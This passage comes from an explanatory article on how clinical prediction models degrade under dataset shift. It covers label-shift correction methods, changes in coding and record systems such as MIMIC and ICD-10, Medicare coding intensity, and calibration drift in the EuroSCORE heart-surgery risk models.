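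They also resampled the data to simulate larger differences. When they set the resistance rate to 40%, the correction reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. This larger gain is less informative about real hospitals, because resampling patients by outcome keeps P(X|Y) fixed, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds. The assumption was not guaranteed to hold in the comparison between hospitals, but the correction had a different advantage there because the researchers used the true resistance rate of the test data. A hospital would have to rely on last year's rate or an estimate.

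Their data also suggest that label shift is not the only change over time. In 21 comparisons, splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 on average. A change in resistance rates alone would have left it the same.

### Estimating the new prevalence without outcomes

A hospital may not know its current prevalence, because diagnoses can take months to confirm. Under label shift, it can estimate the prevalence from the share of patients the model flags:

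flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the flag would pick out 17% of patients at the training prevalence of 10%. If it now picks out 13.5%, the estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would give almost three times that estimate.

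Moreo traces this method to Forman, who called it "adjusted classify and count" in 2008. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) later popularised it in machine learning as black-box shift estimation. When a model chooses between several diagnoses, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. It lists how often patients with each true diagnosis receive each prediction, and the analyst solves one linear equation per diagnosis. The matrix must be invertible, which for a single disease only means that ill and healthy patients have different chances of being flagged. The predicted probabilities need not be calibrated.

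The estimate can be imprecise. With 1,000 new patients, chance variation in the flagged share gives a 95% margin of about three percentage points either side of 5%. With 10,000 patients, the margin is one point. A weaker model would widen the margin, to 15 points for 1,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. Errors in the sensitivity and specificity would add further uncertainty.

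The expectation-maximisation (EM) method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the predicted risks themselves. It has four steps:

1. Take the prevalence in the training data as the first guess.
2. Apply prior correction to every new patient's predicted risk, using the current guess as the new prevalence.
3. Average the corrected risks, and make this average the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

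Suppose a calibrated model gives only two predictions, 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for everyone else, which are the true risks at the training prevalence of 10%. The first guess at the new prevalence is also 10%, so both predictions stay the same. With 13.5% of the new patients flagged, they average 8.4%, which becomes the second guess. This lowers the predictions to 42% and 2.0%, which average 7.5%. The guesses continue to fall, to 7.5%, 6.8%, 6.4% and 6.0%, and settle at 5.0% after about 20 rounds. The corrected risks are then 30% and 1.2%, and further rounds don't change them because their average is also 5.0%.

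If a model can make only two possible predictions, EM and the confusion-matrix method give the same answer. If it predicts a range of probabilities, EM also uses the difference between a patient at 48% risk and one at 90%, which is lost when both are simply flagged.

The initial average of 8.4% would have been correct under covariate shift. A flagged patient's risk would still be 47%, and prevalence would have fallen only because fewer patients had the features that trigger a flag. The same unlabelled records therefore imply a prevalence of 8.4% under covariate shift and 5.0% under the other assumption.

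### Why EM needs calibrated predictions

If the model is overconfident and predicts 60% for flagged patients and 1% for the rest, the confusion-matrix method still gives 5%, because it uses only the flags, but EM estimates 7.9%. Even if nothing had shifted and 17% of patients were flagged, EM would estimate a prevalence of 12% instead of 10%.

The usual remedy is to calibrate the model on labelled patients from the old population before running EM. A common calibration method, temperature scaling, softens overconfident predictions by dividing all their logits by one number. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that, on a standard set of photographs, the average prediction after temperature scaling still differed systematically from the true class frequencies. Adding a separate correction term for each class greatly reduced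 this bias.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, cite earlier work in which EM with this kind of calibration consistently outperformed confusion-matrix methods. They propose a method that depends less on exact probabilities. It first counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, applies prior correction to each using the count so far, and adds the most likely class to the count.

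The new method outperformed EM on handwritten digits and small photographs, but it looks unsuitable for uncommon diseases. In the example above, even a flagged patient has a predicted risk of only 47%, so "healthy" is the most likely class for everyone. The method would count no cases and estimate a prevalence of zero.

Results on less tidy data are more modest. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) simulated label shift in five text collections and tried to correct the predictions of Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. EM reduced the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech, the two collections where Jev was worst calibrated before correction. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error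 far more. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that when a model is miscalibrated, EM's estimate need not approach the true prevalence, however many unlabelled cases it receives.

A proof by Moreo shows why EM cannot avoid this problem. If a model were perfectly calibrated for the new patients, the average of its predictions would equal the disease prevalence among them. Conversely, a method that perfectly estimated prevalence in any group could be used to calibrate the model, since an analyst could apply it to each group of patients with the same score. Estimating prevalence is therefore as hard as calibrating the model for the new population. EM works only by assuming that P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

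A small sample of recent patients with known outcomes makes the task easier. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds a constant b to the logit of every prediction, choosing b so that the average prediction equals the prevalence in the sample. For a calibrated model under pure label shift, b is the constant from prior correction, −0.75 in the earlier example. Under other kinds of shift, the average prediction still matches the sample prevalence, but individual predictions may be wrong. The drawback is that labels lag, so if the outcome is an event within two years, the sample will be at least two years old.

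### When P(X|Y) changes too

Prior correction can damage a model whose predictions were already right. In the two-age-group example, the death rate rose from 4.4% to 6.0% only because more of the patients were older. Prior correction would multiply everyone's odds by 1.39, raising an older patient's risk from 10% to about 13% and a younger patient's from 2% to 2.8%. The average prediction would be 8.1%, a third too high. Matching the average prediction to recent outcomes would leave the predictions unchanged, because the model already predicts 6.0% on average, so b would be 0.

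The error arises because the influx of older patients changed P(X|Y). The older group grew from 28% to 48% of survivors and from 68% to 83% of deaths. The error would be far larger if the death rate had to be estimated without outcomes. If an analyst flagged everyone aged 65 or over, the flag would have a sensitivity of 68% and a false alarm rate of 28% in the training data. Half of the new patients are in the older group, so the confusion-matrix formula would put the death rate at 54%. Prior correction with that figure would give every older patient a 74% risk of dying within a year.

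This example involves predicting an effect from its causes. Flores and colleagues recommend the label shift assumption for diagnosis, which involves predicting a cause from its effects. For many predictions of future events, they advise other methods, such as survival analysis.

Even in diagnosis, P(X|Y) can change. Suppose a hospital starts testing people with milder symptoms, and the flag's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% while prevalence stays at 10%. The share of patients flagged falls from 17% to 14%, from which the formula would wrongly give a prevalence of 5.7%. Prior correction would then lower an unflagged patient's estimated risk from 2.4% to 1.3%, although the true risk has risen to 5.8% because the model now misses more cases.

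### Colonoscopies in 2020

Few published examples of label shift test whether P(X|Y) stayed the same. Ji and colleagues provide an example that can be checked. One of their insurance models predicted whether a patient would have a colonoscopy in the next three months, and the frequency of that outcome fell from 1.2% in 2019 to 0.8% in 2020. They call this change label shift, which is correct under their definition because it covers any change in P(Y).

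If only the prevalence had changed, the best ranking of patients would have been the same in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 model would have kept roughly the same AUROC, and refitting it on 2020 data would have improved it little or not at all. But the 2019 model's AUROC was higher in 2020 than in 2019, and the refitted model ranked the 2020 patients clearly better still. Refitting did not bring a comparable gain in the other years, so the improvement is unlikely to have come simply from using newer data.

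P(X|Y) had therefore probably changed. Ji and colleagues note that US guidelines issued in April 2020 advised postponing non-urgent care. If routine screening largely stopped while patients with symptoms still had colonoscopies, the people having the procedure would have differed from those in 2019 and perhaps been easier to identify. Prior correction would lower a predicted 10% to about 7%, which might bring the average prediction closer to the true rate, but it could not reproduce the refitted model's better ranking.

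### Resistant infections in a Romanian hospital

Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, trained models to identify infections that resisted every antibiotic tested. These made up 75.7% of the hospital's infections with *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium common in intensive care, from 2020 to 2023, but only 37.6% in 2024. Over the same period, the AUROC fell from 0.924 in cross-validation to 0.586 (95% confidence interval 0.468 to 0.695).

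The researchers call the change in prevalence a pronounced label shift and recommend adjusting for it. This would lower the predicted risks but could not restore the AUROC, and a halving of prevalence cannot explain why the AUROC fell so far. Overfitting explains some of the fall, because the models used 65 features and were trained on 177 infections, only 43 of which were not fully resistant. However, the researchers' own correction for overfitting reduced the AUROC only to 0.874, so something else must also have contributed.

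The model's features included the laboratory results for 25 antibiotics, from which the researchers had derived the outcome. A model that had learned this rule should have been almost perfect in any year. But the data recorded untested antibiotics as susceptible, so the same recorded results could have had a different meaning in 2024 if the laboratory tested a different set of drugs that year. The mix of species had also changed. The indicators for two species of *Acinetobacter* had population stability indices of 1.92 and 1.62, far above the usual threshold for substantial drift.

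The number of infections in the test is unclear. The abstract gives 60 for 2024, while the drift analysis gives 93. The second figure is probably right, because 37.6% matches 35 of 93 but no whole number out of 60. Either number is small, but the top of the confidence interval is still well below 0.874, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

Luchian and colleagues tried two fixes. Adding the first fifth of the 2024 infections (fewer than 20 cases) to the training data left the AUROC at 0.584. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.207, but they measured the improvement on the same infections they used to fit the recalibration. A model that gave every infection a 37.6% chance of being resistant would have scored 0.235.

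## How do changes in coding and record-keeping break a model?

In the Romanian data, the entry "susceptible" could mean that an antibiotic had worked in the laboratory or that nobody had tested it. A model receives only such entries, so if a hospital changes the field, code or unit that describes a patient, the model's input changes even though the patient is the same.

Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care from heart rate alone:

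logit(risk) = −4 + 0.04 × (heart rate − 85)

A patient with a heart rate of 135 has a predicted risk of 12%. The hospital then installs new software that stores heart rate in a different field. The old field is now empty, so the program that runs the model fills it with the training average of 85. The predicted risk drops to 2% for this patient and is the same for every other patient. The AUROC falls to 0.5, even though nurses still measure heart rate every hour and it is as informative as before.

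If a laboratory changes the unit it reports in, the field is still filled in, but the values are wrong for the model. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, in milligrams per decilitre. Many other countries use micromoles per litre, which makes the numbers about 88 times as large. If a model adds 0.5 to the logit for each milligram per decilitre, a normal result of 1 that arrives as 88 would add 44, and the predicted risk would be practically 100%. Someone would probably notice such a large error quickly.

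A coding change is harder to notice when the code stays in use but covers different patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a code for heart disease and 50 of them die, a risk of 5%. New rules then move 400 milder cases, eight of whom die, to a code for chest pain. Of the 600 patients who keep the old code, 42 die, or 7%. Nobody's health has changed, but a model fitted under the old rules now underestimates the risk of patients with the heart disease code.

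We can write the recorded data as X = g(Z), where Z is the patient's actual condition and g is how the hospital records it. A new g changes P(X) and usually P(Y|X), even if P(Z) and P(Y|Z) stay the same. Importance weighting cannot correct for a new field, because no old record contains it.

### A new record system in 2008

An early demonstration used MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III covers intensive care at the same Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. In 2008, the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision. The database gives each type of measurement an item number, and these numbers changed with the new system. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

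*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) covers 21,877 first stays in intensive care that lasted at least 36 hours. Its models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care and, separately, a stay of more than three days. The inputs were sex, race and hourly averages of 181 vital signs and laboratory results.

The researchers prepared these measurements in four ways. The simplest kept the 181 item numbers as separate features. The second, principal component analysis, compressed them into 68 numerical summaries. The third used software to match each item's description to a concept in a large medical vocabulary. In the fourth, experts sorted the items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, converted their values to a common unit and averaged them, so items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate".

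They tried each version with logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and two neural networks for time series, LSTM and GRU-D. They also compared three training schedules. In the first, they trained the models on 2001 and 2002 and never updated them. In the other two, they retrained the models every year, either on the previous year alone or on all earlier years. The table gives the results for predicting death with yearly retraining on all earlier years. The largest fall is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

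| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, expert concepts | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, expert concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both versions of the data describe the same patients and outcomes, so a change in patients or treatment cannot explain why the raw items did so much worse. Most of the random forest's fall of 0.29 must come from the change in item numbers. The remaining 0.06 could reflect real changes in care or flaws in the mapping. For predicting long stays, the same model's largest fall was 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with concepts.

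The paper's abstract gives the random forest's figures, but the repair was less complete for the other models. Even with expert concepts, the LSTM's score fell by 0.13, as much as logistic regression's fell with raw items.

Yearly retraining did not prevent these losses. The training data for a 2009 model, drawn from all earlier years, would have recorded heart rate mostly as item 211 and only briefly as item 220045. Of the four models, only GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. Mapping both items to one concept makes the old records useful again immediately.

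The automatic methods were less successful. Principal component analysis did worse than the raw items, perhaps because it calculated its summaries from fields that later became empty. Matching items by their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

The new item numbers referred to the same measurements as the old ones, but when US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, the diagnostic categories changed. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied the effect by training separate models on each year of MIMIC-IV and testing every model on all twelve years. They used random forests and gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The data included 239,246 admissions, of which 2.9% ended in death.

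Because of the common chapters, no model had to use an entirely unfamiliar set of codes, but models still generally performed better on years from the same side of the switch as their training data. After the switch, circulatory and endocrine diseases became less common in the records, while symptoms and abnormal findings became more common. The researchers believe this happened because ICD-10 moved some diagnoses from one chapter to another.

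The death rate stayed stable, but the link between some chapters and death changed. The researchers call this "genuine concept shift". As in the heart disease example, this conditional shift could have happened even if the risk for patients with a given illness stayed the same.

The researchers checked whether the data and the models' performance changed at about the same time. The years formed two clusters based on the features, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and nearly the same two based on the random forest's recall, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Such close agreement would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.02), and the result for the AUROC was similar (P = 0.03).

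These tests establish only that the years group in similar ways, not how much performance was lost. A slow drift over twelve years could also produce an early and a late cluster, so better evidence for an abrupt break is that the years on each side closely resembled one another, with only a short transition between the two periods.

Because the dates are approximate, some patients from 2015 appear under 2014, which may explain why the break seems to come early. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that the approximate dates may also make the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year bands.

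### Longer records and fewer tests

A hospital can also change how much it records without changing any codes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The inputs included diagnoses that software had extracted from clinical notes. At one of the two, a community hospital, the sepsis model triggered an alert in 11.9% of cases in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years.

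The researchers think the extra alerts probably came from the growing number of observations in each record. This is plausible because a longer record is more likely to include something the model associates with sepsis. But longer records alone don't explain the increase, because records also grew at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, where the alert rate stayed at about 13%.

AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients, may now also be making notes longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that linked them to modest time savings and longer notes. A model that uses notes as input could assign a patient a higher risk simply because the scribe recorded more findings.

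Ordering fewer tests can also worsen a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict death within two weeks among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. One hospital cut back on two blood tests, BNP, which indicates strain on the heart, and D-dimer, which can indicate a blood clot. Both changes reduced the model's AUROC for some groups of patients, with a drop of 0.12 for those with respiratory disease.

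The largest loss was 0.26, among patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing. This is odd, because BNP is mainly a heart test. The researchers estimated uncertainty by training the model five times from different random starting points, which doesn't account for chance differences between patients. In some cases, the death rate changed at the same time. The losses may therefore be partly due to chance or other causes.

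A change in equipment may not affect a model. Two of the Toronto hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, in February 2015, and the researchers detected no shift. They compared the model's outputs rather than the test results themselves, so they would have missed a change in the results that barely affected the predictions.

### When the recorded outcome changes

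So far, the features have changed. If only the recording of the outcome changes, a model's predictions may remain correct but look wrong. Suppose a hospital records a share s of all true cases and never records a false one. Then

recorded risk = s × true risk

If better record-keeping raises the share of true cases that are recorded from 40% to 80%, every recorded risk doubles. A model fitted to the old records will then predict half as many cases as are recorded. If the disease is rare and the share recorded is the same for all patients, the AUROC will hardly change.

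Ji and colleagues found a clear case in their insurance claims data. Laboratories use a creatinine test to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and an estimate below 60 corresponds to at least stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the data replaced an older formula for this estimate, called MDRD, with a newer one, CKD-EPI. Results from the two formulas had different codes. Ji and colleagues had defined six outcomes for low kidney function, and their method detected a shift in four.

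A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result might correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018. But if the laboratory had switched to the CKD-EPI formula, the low result appeared under the CKD-EPI code, and the prediction counted as a false alarm. The 2017 model for CKD-EPI results had learned only from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many low results in 2018.

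The researchers then merged the six outcomes into one, whose frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of around 0.91 on the 2018 patients. The newer model had no real advantage, which suggests that kidney disease had not become harder to predict.

Ji and colleagues call this label shift too, but prior correction would have been harmful. It would have lowered patients' predicted risk of kidney disease just because their laboratories had adopted a new formula.

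There may be other such cases. Ji and colleagues found 36 combinations of outcome and year before 2020 in which the previous year's model was clearly worse than a new one. Of these, 32 concerned laboratory results, and the researchers attribute some of them to changes in recording.

The evidence from the German hospitals is less direct. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified sepsis and delirium from the codes that hospitals assign at discharge, but kidney injury by a fixed rule based largely on laboratory values. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. It did not shift for kidney injury at either hospital. The AUROC stayed stable for all three conditions, as expected from the formula above.

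Kidney injury was also much more common than delirium, which could have made its calibration look steadier. The researchers repeated the analysis with fewer patients and with kidney injury made as rare as delirium, and still found no shift. They suggest that discharge codes are more vulnerable to changes in coding policy than laboratory rules.

This remains a hypothesis, because they did not check the codes against patients' charts. The delirium predictions at the heart centre are also evidence against it, because their calibration showed no evident shift even though the labels came from discharge codes. However, the centre had recorded much less delirium before a campaign to recognise and treat it better, and the researchers discarded its data from before 2017 because they suspected that many cases were mislabelled.

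### When codes determine payment

In the United States, diagnosis codes also affect how much insurers and hospitals are paid, so both have a reason to record more of them. Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, receive more money for members with higher risk scores, which come from a model that predicts spending from demographics and diagnoses. The government fits the model to data from patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to list every diagnosis. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress, warns that differences between these patients and Medicare Advantage members distort the predictions.

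According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), more intensive coding made the 2024 risk scores of patients in private plans about 14% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. The government lowers every private-plan score by 5.9% to compensate, which is a simple form of recalibration. But coding varies too much between plans for one factor to suit them all. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was below the adjustment, while eight insurers' coding was more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare.

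The government has also phased in a new version of the model, designed to reduce the effect of coding differences. MedPAC expects the gap to shrink to about 10% in 2026, or 4% after the adjustment. Insurers dispute the commission's figures, and the Becker's Payer Issues article *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* reports that Medicare agency leaders have released their own estimates.

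Hospitals face a similar incentive because insurers pay more for admissions with complications. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They selected hospitals where codes for anaemia after childbirth had increased by at least 30%. In these hospitals, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

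The transfusion rate increased by half, although the insurers describe it as flat. Coded anaemia tripled, however, and it is unlikely that so many more women were losing blood. An insurer's audit at one hospital system found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria. Part of the rise may have corrected earlier under-coding, since the selected hospitals began with about half the rate of the others, where it rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%.

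Wennberg and colleagues suspect that AI tools that write notes and propose billing codes contributed to the increase. Their evidence is mainly that it coincided with the spread of these tools, and they did not compare hospitals with and without the tools. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated. An article from HFMA, an association for healthcare finance professionals, quotes a different explanation, that the tools find conditions already in the record that hospitals used to document or code inconsistently.

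The rise in coding would make an old prediction model less accurate whether or not the new codes were correct. A model fitted in 2022 to predict the anaemia code in these hospitals would have predicted only a third of the coded cases in 2025. If the code were a feature instead, it would have become a weaker indicator of transfusion. The share of coded patients who had a transfusion fell from 20% to 10%, assuming that every woman who had one also had the code.

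### Mapping codes to concepts

In both the Boston and kidney cases, the remedy was to map several codes to one clinical concept. This works best when the codes describe the same quantity, as the two heart rate items do, and is less exact when the quantities differ slightly. For example, Nestor and colleagues averaged blood sugar from finger-prick, serum and whole-blood tests, which gave their models more complete data but removed any information in the choice of test.

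Converting diagnoses from ICD-9 to ICD-10 is hard because ICD-10 is more detailed. An analyst can merge several ICD-10 codes into one ICD-9 code, but cannot tell which of those ICD-10 codes a patient with the ICD-9 code would have received. In *Development and Population-Based Prognostic Utility Assessment of an ICD-10-CM-Based Prediction Model*, researchers used tables to convert diagnoses from 2009 and 2010, then built a model that identifies weak pumping by the heart. They expect that a model trained directly on ICD-10 codes would be more accurate.

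Broad groups avoid some of these choices but discard detail. When Fernández-Narro and colleagues merged procedure codes, most of the ICD-9 chapters would have fallen into one group, "Medical and Surgical", so they split that group into 13 parts. Cancer registries have a similar problem when the rules for staging tumours change. Hospitals that adopt ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022, will also need new mappings.

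Someone also has to create and maintain the map. Nestor and colleagues built theirs by hand for one database, and they note that another record system would need a new one, with help from clinicians. A standard data format does not remove this work. Ji and colleagues' claims data were already in a widely used standard format, which listed the two kidney formulas separately because they are technically different measurements.

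Mapping old codes to new ones cannot correct for hospitals using a code more often. The anaemia code, for example, was the same in 2022 and 2025, so there was nothing to map. One alternative is to derive diagnoses from the rest of the record instead of from the codes that staff assign. *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes Better than Human-Assigned ICD Codes* (2025) reports that machine-learned codes improved the AUROC for outcomes such as death or rehospitalisation by 6.1%. Such codes might be less sensitive to billing rules, but they would still depend on what doctors write and which tests they order.

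### Hidden dates

Researchers can study these changes only if they know when each patient received care, and public databases often hide this to protect privacy. MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. The time between events in one patient's care stays correct, but researchers cannot tell which of two patients was treated first. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to learn the actual years.

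Researchers without such access usually split the patients at random. The training data then includes records from both systems, so the model can learn the old and new item numbers before it is tested. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 in a random split but averaged 0.76 when tested on later years. With expert concepts, it had 0.86 in the random split and averaged 0.85 on later years. The random split therefore overstated performance more with raw items, which worked less well under the new system.

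Analysts can partly work around this by using the item numbers, which show whether a stay in MIMIC-III came before or after the 2008 change. They can then train a model on data from one system and test it on data from the other. However, this gives only one comparison and cannot distinguish a sudden loss of performance from one that grew over several years.

MIMIC-IV's three-year bands allow a rough chronological test, but the 2014 to 2016 band includes records from before and after the move to ICD-10. A hospital testing a model on its own records has the exact dates, so it can separate the two.

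## What happens when treatments, policies or the model itself change patients' outcomes?

When a treatment improves or an insurer changes its rules, patients' outcomes can change even if a hospital sees the same kinds of patients and records them in the same way. This is a conditional shift, since patients with the same features now have a different risk.

In the earlier hospital example, 30% of patients are 65 or over and have a 10% risk of dying within a year, while younger patients have a 2% risk. A model that uses age predicts an average risk of 4.4%. If a new treatment, which the model doesn't have as a feature, halves everyone's risk, the death rate falls to 2.2%. The model then predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but its AUROC stays at 0.70. If the treatment halves only the older patients' risk, the death rate falls to 2.9%, and the AUROC falls to 0.61 because the two groups now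 have more similar risks.

### Heart surgery from 2001 to 2011

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery from features such as age, other illnesses and the type of operation. Its developers built the first version in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries (Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*). Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

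| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed deaths per predicted death | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Predicted mortality rose while surgery became safer. The formula stayed the same throughout, so the rise came entirely from changes in the recorded features. Patients were older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack.

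A rough calculation separates the two changes. If the ratio of observed to predicted deaths had stayed at 0.73, mortality at the end would have been about 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that. The change in features alone would therefore have raised mortality by about 1.5 percentage points, but something else lowered it by about 2.8 points.

Better care is the most natural explanation, and it may also account for part of the change in features. The researchers who analysed the operations suggested that surgeons had become more willing to accept high-risk patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. If so, these improvements changed both P(Y|X) and P(X).

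*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a national series from 2002 to 2016, supports this explanation. The evidence is strongest for patients aged 80 or over, because their average EuroSCORE prediction rose only from 14.2% to 15.0% while their mortality fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. Among those aged 70 to 79, the prediction rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

Two other changes could explain part of the gap. Hospitals use these predictions to compare their results, so surgeons have a reason to record every risk factor, which would raise the predicted risk even if the patients had not changed. Surgeons may also have become better at choosing patients who were fitter than their recorded features suggested.

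EuroSCORE's AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without getting steadily worse. This is what we would expect if surgery became safer by a similar proportion for most kinds of patients, as in the first version of the example above.

Prior correction would have only partly fixed EuroSCORE's overprediction. Suppose a hospital had corrected the model's average prediction at the start and later adjusted it for the fall in mortality from 4.1% to 2.8%. The adjustment would multiply every patient's odds by 0.67 and give an average prediction of about 3.8% at the end, still a third too high. The formula uses only the fall in mortality, which understates the improvement because the later patients were sicker.

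### Newer models on UK operations, 2012 to 2019

EuroSCORE II came out in 2012 and is based on data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. Two papers from a group in Bristol compare it with newly trained models on 227,087 operations in the UK between January 2012 and March 2019. The group trained the new models on operations up to the end of 2016 and tested them on the later ones. All the models used EuroSCORE II's 18 features.

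The first paper is *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The table gives its main results but omits one poorly calibrated model.

| Model | AUROC, 2012–2016 | AUROC, 2017–2019 | Calibration error, 2012–2016 | Calibration error, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |
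| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| Neural network | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.0032 | 0.0039 |

None of these models became worse at ranking patients by risk in the later period. Calibration worsened slightly for all but the neural network, and Sinha and colleagues found that every model tended to overestimate risk more over time. EuroSCORE II overestimated risk at every level of predicted risk. This pattern is consistent with surgery still becoming safer, although on a much smaller scale than in the previous decade.

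The second paper, *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, appears to contradict the first. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) followed the same models month by month from 2017 and report strong evidence that all of them got worse. Their fitted trends imply that the AUROC fell over the 27 months by about 0.01 for the random forest, 0.02 for gradient boosting and 0.04 for the neural network.

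The models started 2017 unusually well. Gradient boosting began at 0.843 and ended at about 0.825, almost the same as in the training years. The neural network, however, ended about 0.02 below its earlier level. Twenty-seven months is also a short period for separating a lasting trend from the seasonal changes that the researchers observed.

The decline is harder to interpret because their main measure combines five metrics, including the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that depends on how common deaths are. They also ran significance tests on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to compare early 2017 with early 2019. An analyst can generate as many resampled versions as they like, so even a tiny difference can appear certain.

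Dong and colleagues rank EuroSCORE II far below the other models, partly based on an expected calibration error that cannot be right. They report 0.359, compared with 0.0052 in the first paper. The model's average prediction and the actual mortality were both around 3%, so its predictions could not have been wrong by 36 percentage points on average.

Neither paper isolates a conditional shift. Dong and colleagues point to changes in the features, especially a sharp change in the mix of planned and urgent operations in two of the periods when performance dropped. Record-keeping may also have contributed, because the researchers treated most missing risk factors as absent. If hospitals began to fill in their forms more completely, patients would have seemed sicker.

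Overprediction alone does not prove that a model has become outdated. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg et al., 2023) tested EuroSCORE II on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Predicted quarterly mortality ranged from 3.4% to 4.2%, while actual mortality ranged from 1.9% to 3.6%. The paper found no substantial change in the model's performance, even though the share of operations that were planned fell from 75% to 54%. The model had overestimated risk from the start, which suggests that Dutch patients differed from those in the development data. However, only about 103 patients died in an average quarter, so a modest trend could have gone unnoticed.

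Iacobescu and colleagues cite studies in which EuroSCORE II underestimates mortality and others in which it overestimates it. A hospital therefore needs results from several years to tell whether the model has become outdated or just fits the hospital's patients poorly. EuroSCORE's website nevertheless attributes calibration drift to changing patients and surgical techniques, and its developers have been working on a third version.

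### When an insurer stops paying

A payment rule can change an outcome without any change in patients' health. Ji and colleagues trained a model to predict whether, in the next three months, someone would have an inpatient consultation, in which a hospital doctor asks a specialist for advice. Between 2018 and 2019, the frequency of this outcome fell from 0.52% to 0.35% overall, from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with heart failure, and from 3.5% to 1.2% among those with narrowed coronary arteries.

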